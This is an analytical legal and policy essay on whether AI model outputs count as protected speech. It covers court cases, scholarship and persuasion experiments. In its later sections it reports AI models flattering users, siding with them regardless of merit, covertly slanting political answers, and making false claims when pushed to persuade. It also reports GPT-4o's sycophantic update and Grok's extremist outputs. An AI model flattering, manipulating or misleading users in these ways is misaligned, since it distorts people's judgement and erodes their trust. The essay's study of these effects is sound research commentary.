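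Civil-liberties groups asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned of "devastating consequences" for free speech if outputs had no protection. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. Conway's refusal doesn't bind other judges, and, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out, the settlement leaves it standing without appellate review.

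Other courts have ruled on AI outputs without deciding whether they are anyone's editorial choice. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also in May 2025, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to a ChatGPT answer much as if a publisher had printed it. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations in its AI's outputs. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), she found that Starbuck had adequately alleged publication to third parties. In defamation law, however, "publication" only means that someone other than the victim received the statement, even on a postcard, so the ruling doesn't make Google an editor.

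Starbuck's evidence included output from Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this output was unreliable too. Google may well be right, but its reply is hard to reconcile with the idea that an output is the company's considered expression.

The next ruling may again come from Florida, where a widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment is no defence (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). By late November, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

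### Three arguments that nobody is speaking

Several scholars would go further than Conway and hold that outputs are nobody's protected speech.

Austin and Levy argue in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that words are a person's speech only if the person knows what the words are when saying them. The speaker may choose words badly or be misunderstood, but still knows which words were said. They think courts never had to state this rule because all earlier speech satisfied it. Ordinary computer code also satisfies it, since programmers write the rules and the machine follows them predictably. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, and its predictions always carry some chance of error. A platform that bans hate speech and enforces the ban with such a system will therefore publish some hate speech, without knowing when or where.

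Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, puts more weight on what the developer is trying to make. A video-game designer sets out to tell a particular story, whereas a general-purpose assistant is valuable because it can produce almost anything, including opinions its makers have never considered or would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' own expression. The user isn't the speaker either, because people usually ask a question to get something they didn't already have in mind. Salib expects effective safety laws to limit outputs directly, for example on biological weapons, and thinks such laws would be hard to uphold if courts gave outputs full speech protection.

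The comparison with parents understates a developer's control. Developers can grade a model on thousands of sample answers, discard versions they dislike, and insert standing instructions before every conversation, none of which parents can do with a child. But neither a parent nor a developer reviews each sentence before the child or the model produces it, and Salib's argument depends on little more than that.

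Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that speech requires intent. A black armband worn in protest is speech because the wearer means something by it, while scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. They argue that a model means nothing by its words and that its developer doesn't mean any particular output. They add that no large developer had claimed a model's outputs as its own views, and that Google tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent Google's views.

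Some of Atkinson and colleagues' claims about what models can't do are out of date, but their argument doesn't depend on them, since even a very capable model isn't a person with constitutional rights. Their factory example is less convincing, because cloth scraps are waste, whereas a readable answer is what the developer set out to produce. They also concede that protection becomes more likely as a developer directs a model more closely towards a distinct output. That is a large concession, because much of post-training consists of directing the model.

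### How well the replies work

Barthold answers that Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land, and nobody knows every opinion on a library's shelves, yet the First Amendment protects both the paintings and the library. Barthold argues that if a person made a choice anywhere in the process, a court should ask only whether the finished product is expressive.

Neither example quite fits. Pollock could look at the canvas before showing it to anyone, and every book in the library had an author who knew what was in it. A better example is John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4* (1951), in which performers operate 12 radios. The score tells them how to change the tuning and volume, but nobody knows beforehand what the audience will hear. An American city surely couldn't ban the piece on the ground that nobody was speaking. But if a radio picked up a slander against the mayor,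 it would be odd to accuse Cage of slander. The piece is Cage's expression even though the sounds in it are not his statements. The same could be true of a model and its outputs.

The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) filed in *Garcia* by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replies differently, by describing the human decisions behind a chatbot. Its most useful example is ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed by hand. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about the rest of the family, but if the user mentioned "my father", it asked about the father. Weizenbaum wrote these rules, yet he couldn't have known everything ELIZA would output, because it built many replies from the user's own words.

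ELIZA poses a problem for Austin and Levy's argument. If its replies were Weizenbaum's speech because he knew the rules that produced them, then a speaker doesn't have to know the exact words. We would then have to decide how specific the rules must be, and a modern developer's rules are more specific on some subjects than on others.

Elsewhere the brief is too quick to call something a choice. It treats biased image labels as expressive choices even if the workers who made them were unaware of the bias. It also argues that when Microsoft's chatbot astonished a journalist by describing secret destructive desires, the output reflected his own wishes because he had unknowingly prompted it to play that part. If people can make choices unconsciously and give instructions without noticing, almost nothing a model produces could count as an accident.

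In *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, Moses rejects Austin and Levy's test but doesn't side with the developers. Moses argues that the output isn't protected when the model generates it, because it isn't human speech at that point and the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech without some connection to a user or receiver. This leaves room for protection once somebody reads the text, which happens within seconds with an assistant.

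In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) asks how anyone would administer a rule that protects human text but not machine text. Suppose a state requires labels only on machine-written election advocacy. A campaign volunteer told an AI agent weeks ago to promote a candidate, and it has drafted and posted by itself since. It is unclear whether the volunteer is speaking, and detection software can't settle it. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI-written text in 2023 for low accuracy, and researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often. Branum expects institutions to instead demand proof that a real person holds the account. That would take away people's anonymity without showing who wrote the words.

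This is a strong objection to a general rule for everything posted online. It is weaker for conversations with an assistant, where nobody disputes that the developer's own system produced the answer. Branum accepts that a law aimed at a known chatbot provider avoids the problem. The objection also concerns the burdens a rule would impose, so it can't show that a developer is speaking through its model.

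### The reader's right

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested a way to avoid much of this search for a speaker. They argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI outputs, partly for the sake of the people who create and use the models, but also because the public has a right to receive information (the listener's right).

The best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of *Peking Review* and didn't think he should have to ask the government for it. The Supreme Court agreed, relying on Lamont's rights as a reader rather than any rights of the Chinese publisher. In 1976 the Court similarly protected consumers when it struck down Virginia's ban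 on advertising prescription drug prices.

The listener's right can therefore protect an output from the state without making the developer an editor. If a state forbade assistants to criticise its governor, a user could object that the state was deciding what she may read. EFF gives almost the same example, warning that without protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. The user could make her objection whether the criticism came from a developer's rule, a pattern in the training data or chance. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* calls the hunt for a human speaker a "misguided side quest".

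This reasoning has a gap, because people wrote *Peking Review*. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a right to receive speech needs some speech to receive. Nobody has a constitutional right to listen to a parrot, they point out, or to keep looking at a rock in a park because it seems profound. Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone else's right to speak. Conway took a similar view in *Garcia*, where the company could assert its users' rights but still had to prove that the output was speech. Salib takes a middle position, arguing that listeners have a real interest in outputs but that laws burdening this interest should face an easier test than strict scrutiny.

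A state that bans criticism of its governor is trying to control what people think, whether a person or a model composed the criticism. Preventing that is one of the main purposes of the First Amendment. The parrot and the rock are poor comparisons for an answer about the governor, because a city that removes a rock usually has no such aim. So courts have good reason to extend the listener's right to answers like this, although no appellate court has yet done so for an assistant.

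The European Convention on Human Rights also covers the freedom to receive information, though it gives governments more room to justify restrictions than US law does.

The listener's right protects a developer less than editorial discretion does, because the right belongs to the user. For example, a law requiring developers to publish their system prompts would give users more information, so a developer could hardly challenge it on their behalf and would have to rely on a right of its own. The listener's right also doesn't morally justify a developer in slanting its answers, just as Lamont's right to read *Peking Review* didn't make the magazine fair.

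### When nobody can check every sentence

FIRE treats the lack of an editor as a reason for protection. Its argument starts from a case in which two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms in 1988, ate some that the book identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable. It feared that liability would stop authors from writing about practical subjects where mistakes can hurt people, such as cutting trees or keeping bees.

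FIRE expects developers to respond to broad liability in the same way, by restricting some of the most useful answers, such as which chemicals to use to clean a bathroom. The risk of losing useful information may be greater with assistants than with books, because a developer that can't predict which sentences will be risky may have to make its model avoid the whole subject.

The Supreme Court reasoned along these lines in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had held booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, even if they didn't know what was in it. The Court expected booksellers to respond by stocking only books they had inspected, which would have left the public with fewer lawful books.

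This is a serious reason to be careful about liability without fault, but it doesn't support the claim that each output is the developer's editorial choice. It fits better with the opposite claim, because the bookseller's best point was that he might not have read the book. A developer can consistently say that it chose the model's general approach and not the sentence about mushrooms, but then it can't also claim an editor's authority over that sentence. However, a developer can test its model with thousands of mushroom questions before release, a way of finding mistakes that a bookseller never had.

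### How closely models follow written rules

Experiments can partly show whether a developer's choices reach its models' outputs. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues took more than 100 statements from developers' published rules, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developers' own models to judge whether the answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. This test sets a modest standard, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules as the developer's own models interpret them. Automated judges make mistakes, however, so some of the gap may come from the grading.

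*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, reports how 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests that the researchers generated to force a choice between worthwhile values. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The five OpenAI models checked against the company's Model Spec violated it 5 to 13 times as often in the cases that produced strong disagreement. The AI systems that graded the answers often disagreed about what the rules required.

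Both studies used models from 2025 and deliberately looked for failures, so they don't show how often today's models fail on ordinary questions. Newspapers also break their own rules, and a few violations wouldn't prove that a newspaper has no editorial policy.

The graders' disagreement matters more because if careful readers can't agree on what a rule requires in some situation, the developer probably hasn't decided what the model should do there, in which case the model's answer can't be carrying out the developer's decision. When a newspaper's policy is unclear, an editor has to decide, and her decision is then the paper's. So a model specification is good evidence of editorial choice in the cases it settles and weak evidence in the rest.

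### When the behaviour surprised the developer

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Asian Vikings, Black Nazis and a racially mixed group of American Founding Fathers. Barthold treats this as proof of editorial control. People were angry because they knew Google could change the results, and Google did so under pressure.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may welcome variety. On this account, Google chose to promote variety but did not intend the images of Black Nazi soldiers. Barthold is right about the policy, but someone who doubts that outputs are editorial choices could reasonably cite those images.

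After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and praised bad ideas, even though the company's written policy, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seemed to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the measurements looked good and the company released it.

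Rewarding approval was itself a choice, as a defender of the publisher comparison could reply. An editor who pays reporters by the click also makes a choice, and bears some responsibility for the sensational stories that follow. But nobody would call sensationalism the paper's editorial line if its rulebook forbade it.

In court, the parties may describe such behaviour in whatever way helps them. The complaint in the stalking victim's suit against OpenAI, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, alleges that the company designed GPT-4o "to never say no" and that the model assured the man he was a "level 10 in sanity". A plaintiff seeking damages has reason to call this a design decision, and the developer to call it an accident. When a state proposes to regulate outputs, developers have the opposite incentive and describe them as the result of careful choices. How the behaviour came about is better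 evidence of whether it was a choice than how either side describes it.

Grok had two well-known failures in 2025, and they differed in this respect. In May it began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. CDT and EFF write that programmers had instructed it to emphasise this message, and they treat the replies as an expressive choice. The newspaper article they cite is from August 2024, months too early to support this. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and against company policy. On either account, a person wrote an instruction and the model followed it. The replies were therefore somewhat like an editorial, though on xAI's account it was one that an employee ran without the newspaper's approval.

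Grok's praise of Hitler in July was different. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Both instructions were somebody's choice, and together they led Grok to praise Hitler in conversations that already contained extremist posts. The company apologised.

### Degrees of control

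A yes-or-no answer doesn't suit these cases, because the developer controlled some of the outputs much more than others.

A developer has the best claim to editorial discretion in Barrett's easy case, where an output carries out an explicit rule, as when a Chinese model refuses to discuss Taiwan. The developer decided the content by setting the rule before the user typed anything, so it matters little that no editor read the refusal.

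The claim of editorial choice is weaker for a trained tendency. Suppose a model usually gives cautious answers about immigration because the developer told the people rating its answers to prefer caution. The developer chose the general approach but none of the wording. A developer that claims such a tendency as its editorial choice should be able to identify the rubric or data responsible and show that changing it changes the answers to many differently worded questions. A single answer is weak evidence because the next user may get a different one.

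A developer cannot claim an accident, such as the wrong closing time or the images of Black Nazis, as an editorial choice. But an accident can later become a choice. If a developer learns that its model consistently favours one party and decides to leave it that way, it has adopted the slant, much as a newspaper adopts an error it discovers and refuses to correct.

American law already makes judgments of degree like this in copyright. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* asks whether free-speech law could draw on the approach of the Copyright Office, which considers how much a person contributed to a machine-made work. Its example is a man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, the words and the places to publish. He has a political aim, but he has contributed much less than someone who edits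 each post. Because copyright law assigns ownership rather than restraining censorship, courts shouldn't simply adopt its threshold in free-speech cases.

How much control a developer has over an answer should affect what a state may do. An order to reverse a developer's explicit rule about a political subject overrides the developer's decision. If a state instead requires developers to test for flattery and fix it when it appears by accident, there is no such decision to override, although a developer might still object to the cost or to having to publish the results. A ban on a category of answers, such as criticism of the governor, would implicate the listener's right whether or not the developer intended those answers.

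## Whether a private, tailored conversation differs from a published page

A developer may choose its model's rules as deliberately as an owner chooses a newspaper's editorial position, but users see the results in private conversations rather than on a page that all readers share.

Critics of the publisher comparison tend to call this difference "personalisation", which lumps together several things:

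- The assistant writes its reply for one person.
- It answers back.
- It may remember earlier conversations.
- It tends to agree with the user.
- Nobody else sees the exchange, so rivals can't rebut it and the public can't compare copies.

Researchers have tested some of these features separately, mostly by measuring how much a conversation changes someone's political opinions. Their findings don't depend on American law, but that law determines how a state may respond to them.

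### Fitting the argument to the person

The largest experiments suggest that tailoring an argument adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models also received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and the researchers trained others on details such as age and party. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

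Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Recasting the argument to suit people's moral values moved opinions less than that basic instruction did.

A smaller experiment once seemed to show that personal data mattered a great deal. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) matched 900 people with either a human or GPT-4 for a short, timed debate. Some opponents received the participant's age, education, political affiliation and similar facts. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without them. They also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, a comparison that isolates the effect of tailoring.

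That second claim was a mistake. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that a calculation error had made the difference look statistically significant. In the corrected estimate, tailoring still raises the odds of persuasion by 49 per cent, but the uncertainty ranges from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The experiment was too small to settle the question. Tailoring may also matter more in short debates like these, where GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at a time and it couldn't rely on a mass of evidence. However, *Tailored Truths* (2025) found that a personalised model in a debate persuaded people less than fixed written arguments did.

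These experiments tested whether a model can use a profile to win an argument. They provide little evidence about the tailoring that mattered in *Lowe v. SEC*, advice about one client's own affairs. A tenant who uploads her lease may rely on the answer because it is about her lease, whether or not anyone is trying to persuade her.

### Answering back

Conversation seems to matter more than tailoring, but the evidence is mixed. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of chatting with the AI. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

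This looks like good evidence of a difference from newspapers, since an editorial is also a fixed message. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants probably read far more than 200 words, so a long newspaper feature might have narrowed the gap.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on teachers who bring their politics into the classroom. GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote a tailored message, argued over six turns, or held a six-turn interview that drew out participants' own reasons for changing their minds. On average, these approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other three was clearly better than the generic message. The interviewer offered no new information, which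 suggests that information alone doesn't explain why people changed their opinions.

Still, the volume of information explains a lot of the models' persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they persuaded more, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

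The researchers then coached the debaters and made a model write at roughly human length and speed. Its advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation had fallen from about 37 to about 12. (*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from 2025, had found no clear overall difference between models and people, but the studies it combined varied widely.)

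A newspaper can print many facts about a subject, but unlike an AI assistant, it can't choose the next ones in response to a reader's objection. Newspaper readers and assistant users can both stop to think, but the quick back-and-forth of a chat doesn't encourage it.

### How long the effect lasts, and how much of it is true

The best-known experiment on elections, by Lin and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

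*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the candidate the model argued for by two or three points on a 100-point scale. Opponents of the candidate moved more than supporters. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, perhaps because few of them had firm opinions about it.

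Much of this effect wears off. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect did. In a 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but a developer's users usually have more than one.

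Models also become less accurate when they argue hard. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when researchers told it to argue with information. In all three countries, Lin and colleagues found that the models supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

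The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A likelier explanation for the falsehoods is that a model that must keep producing claims runs out of good ones. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was wrong.

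### What newspapers do to their readers

Newspapers also change minds, and researchers have measured this outside the laboratory. Before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan randomly assigned households to receive a free ten-week subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, one to the conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. An early version of their paper estimated that the *Post* increased support for the Democratic candidate by eight percentage points, a large effect. But the published version, from 2009, found that the *Times* also moved its readers towards the Democrat, and that neither newspaper changed what people knew or their stated opinions on issues. Both newspapers may have helped the Democrat because the news that autumn was bad for Republicans.

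Chiang and Knight (2011) studied newspaper endorsements, which openly tell readers how to vote. They compared surveys of voters taken before and after newspapers endorsed presidential candidates in 2000 and 2004. Endorsements won votes, but far fewer when readers expected them. They estimated that *The New York Times*'s endorsement of Al Gore persuaded less than 1 per cent of its readers to switch, while the most surprising endorsements that year persuaded about 3 per cent.

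Setting these figures beside the ten points from Canada doesn't show that assistants are several times as powerful. A person who moves from 40 to 50 on a scale of support for a candidate may still vote for the other one. The AI experiments mostly paid people for their attention and gave the model a side to argue, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a tax proposal usually wants an explanation. The Virginia households received a paper every day for weeks, while the AI experiments mostly measured the effect of a single session. None of the AI experiments gave people one slanted assistant to use daily until an election, which would be the closest match to the subscription experiment.

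It is safer to conclude that in a ten-minute typed conversation, an assistant that is trying to persuade can do at least as well as a good human advocate. That is a reason to worry about a developer using its assistant to campaign, but it doesn't show that ordinary answers sway people more than a daily newspaper does.

### Whether users notice a slant

Chiang and Knight's readers could discount an endorsement because they knew the paper. An assistant's user often has less to go on.

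In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing money among schools, police, veterans and welfare. Participants discussed their plans with a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without knowing which. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Only about 54 per cent of those who had a slanted model noticed the slant, and they seemed to change their budgets as much as the rest, though the sample was too small to be sure of this. Similarly, participants in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) generally treated a slanted chatbot as a neutral helper.

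Telling people in advance that a chatbot is biased against their party does make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and the strongest version of this warning cut the model's effect by 28 per cent. These participants also wrote more and argued back more.

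Newspaper readers discount a predictable endorsement in a similar way, and this result supports the view that a developer with a political line should announce it. But the discount was modest, since almost three-quarters of the effect remained. It also meant that people who distrusted the model kept more of their misconceptions, because the model's arguments in this experiment supported the economists' consensus.

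People find slant easier to see when they are looking for it. Researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. This measures how the answers looked to Americans and doesn't prove that they were unfair. But it shows that slant is much easier to spot for someone who has been given several models' answers and told to judge them than for a user who has one answer and nothing to compare it with.

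### Memory and agreement

The experiments provide less evidence about memory. A profile of the user's age and opinions is a rough substitute for it, and profiles added little persuasive effect. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. A columnist can also earn the trust of someone who has read them for 20 years, but can't tailor a column to details of that reader's life that an assistant with memory might know, such as a recent divorce.

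Researchers know more about how often assistants agree with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

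The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In the more realistic one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model that was either flattering or not. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains on users' approval therefore has a reason to allow flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. According to *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, users typically underestimate this bias.

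Newspapers flatter their readers too. Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2010 that the slant of American newspapers followed the politics of their readers much more closely than the identity of their owners. But a newspaper has to choose one audience to please, and its critics can read what it tells that audience. An assistant answers each user separately and in private, so it may tell two flatmates who describe the same argument that each of them was right.

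This kind of agreement is hard to call an editorial line, because an editor with a line must sometimes disappoint readers. American law may recognise the difference. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it was not dealing with feeds that give users whatever they seem to want, without any content standards of the platform's own. A developer that trains its model to be warm has chosen a tone and can defend that choice as editorial, but it would struggle to make the same defence of a model that takes the user's side, whatever that side is.

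### No public copy

Suppose a town is about to vote on borrowing $40 million for a new school. The local paper prints an editorial saying the loan will cost the average household $90 a year. The true figure is $210, and the next morning an opponent of the plan writes in with the calculation. Readers can compare the two figures, and if the paper refuses to correct its number, everyone can see that it refused.

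Now suppose 3,000 residents ask an assistant and most of them get the $90 figure. The opponents don't know this, so they don't answer it. A resident who becomes suspicious can post her conversation online, but the developer can fairly reply that one answer may be untypical. The vote may be over before anyone works out what the assistant usually told people.

Political campaigns have long persuaded people in private, by sending canvassers to voters' doorsteps and leaflets to chosen streets. But a canvasser usually says whom she works for, and thousands of canvassers would find it hard to keep a shared script secret. A single change to an assistant's model can alter thousands of conversations at once and leave no evidence that a user could point to.

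In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended either change. A newspaper whose accuracy fell that much would leave the evidence in its back issues, whereas this drop came to light because researchers collected thousands of conversations with each version. *Playing with the dials of belief* similarly complains that people outside the large developers can see little of how assistants are configured, how often the settings change or what the combined effects are.

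Publishing everyone's conversations would be a bad remedy, because much of their value comes from their privacy. Regularly testing assistants with a fixed set of questions and keeping old versions of a model available to researchers would each recover part of the record. Neither would show what an assistant told a particular user an hour into a conversation. The comparison with publishers is weakest here, because much of the case for leaving newspapers alone is that their rivals and readers can answer them.

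### How defenders of the comparison reply

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether a medium loses protection because it is interactive. The Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state had argued that games are different because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, thought this was nothing new, because readers of choose-your-own-adventure stories had been deciding what happens next since at least 1969, and any good book draws its reader in. Barthold notes that the opinion also describes similar earlier panics over dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books.

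*Brown* makes it hard to argue that assistants should have less protection merely because they are interactive. It offers less guidance on privacy and tailoring. Anyone worried about a video game could buy a copy and play it, but nobody can buy a copy of someone else's conversation. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, also warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as a familiar older one.

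Defenders also point out that the user picks the subject, can demand a source and can ask for the best argument on the other side, which she can't get from an editorial on request. This is an advantage over print, and a careful user of an assistant may end up better informed than a careful reader of one newspaper. But challenging an answer takes some knowledge. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, participants also asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, and in 81 per cent of the opening questions they simply asked what the subject was. People in that position can't easily tell what the answer has left out. In the 2026 experiments, the models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

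Many newspaper apps also tailor what they show, arranging stories by what each reader has clicked on before. But these apps choose among articles that other people can also read, so a politician attacked in one can still find it and reply. A newspaper app that wrote a separate editorial for each subscriber would raise most of the same problems as an assistant.

The most important reply is that persuasion isn't an injury. "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful," Barthold writes. That seems right as far as it goes. People in several of these experiments changed their minds after reading evidence, much of it accurate, and a state that restricted a medium for being convincing would defeat the purpose of free speech. The findings on false claims and unnoticed slant are better grounds for concern, because that concern doesn't depend on a change of mind being harmful in itself. The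 European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction, prohibiting AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

### California's law on flattery

In 2026 California enacted Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, which regulates several things that no newspaper does. It covers "companion chatbots", and its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. FIRE, which opposes the law, reports that operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling minors it is human, encouraging them to hide their use of it, or discouraging them from telling suitable people about a danger to their health or safety. The same duty covers claiming a "special or unique understanding" of a minor based on a supposed relationship, and praising a minor excessively for the context.

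Unless a parent changes the settings, the law also bars the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations or sending notifications, and it limits a child to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Officials can fine operators, and individuals can sue them.

FIRE objects that nobody can say what counts as excessive praise, so operators will suppress lawful speech to be safe. It relies on *Brown*, which held that protecting children doesn't give a state a general power to decide which ideas they may encounter. It says the limits on time and memory replace a developer's editorial choices with the government's. It also expects the law to reduce adults' privacy somewhat, because an operator must either rely on a signal of each user's age or treat everyone as a child.

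The vagueness objection is a good one. A maths tutor that tells a struggling 12-year-old she is brilliant may be flattering her or teaching well, and a court would have trouble deciding which. FIRE's suggestion that we imagine the same rules for books works less well for some of the other provisions. A novel can contain a character who claims to understand a lonely girl better than her parents do, but it can't tell a particular girl this after three months of conversation with her and advise her not to mention it at home. A ban on claiming to be human is even easier to defend, because the claim is false and the operator knows it.

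California may also need better evidence than it has. In *Brown*, the Court dismissed studies that showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on children. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the flattering model, which makes their evidence stronger in one respect, but they measured people's intentions right after a conversation, not lasting harm to children.

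The memory setting probably has the best chance in court, because officials can apply it without judging what the chatbot said. But a teenager with a chronic illness would have to explain her condition again every time she asked about it, unless a parent turned the memory on.

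## Whether a few assistants serving a billion people resemble a competitive press

People tolerate a partisan newspaper partly because rivals can answer it and readers can buy a different one. Rivals can't easily answer what an assistant says in a private conversation, so users' main protection is being able to switch to another assistant. This offers little protection if every assistant gives the same answer, or if hardly anyone switches for political reasons.

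### How many people use each assistant

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app has reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that OpenAI counts weekly users and its rivals count monthly ones, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers in November 2026, a figure that includes both individuals and businesses.

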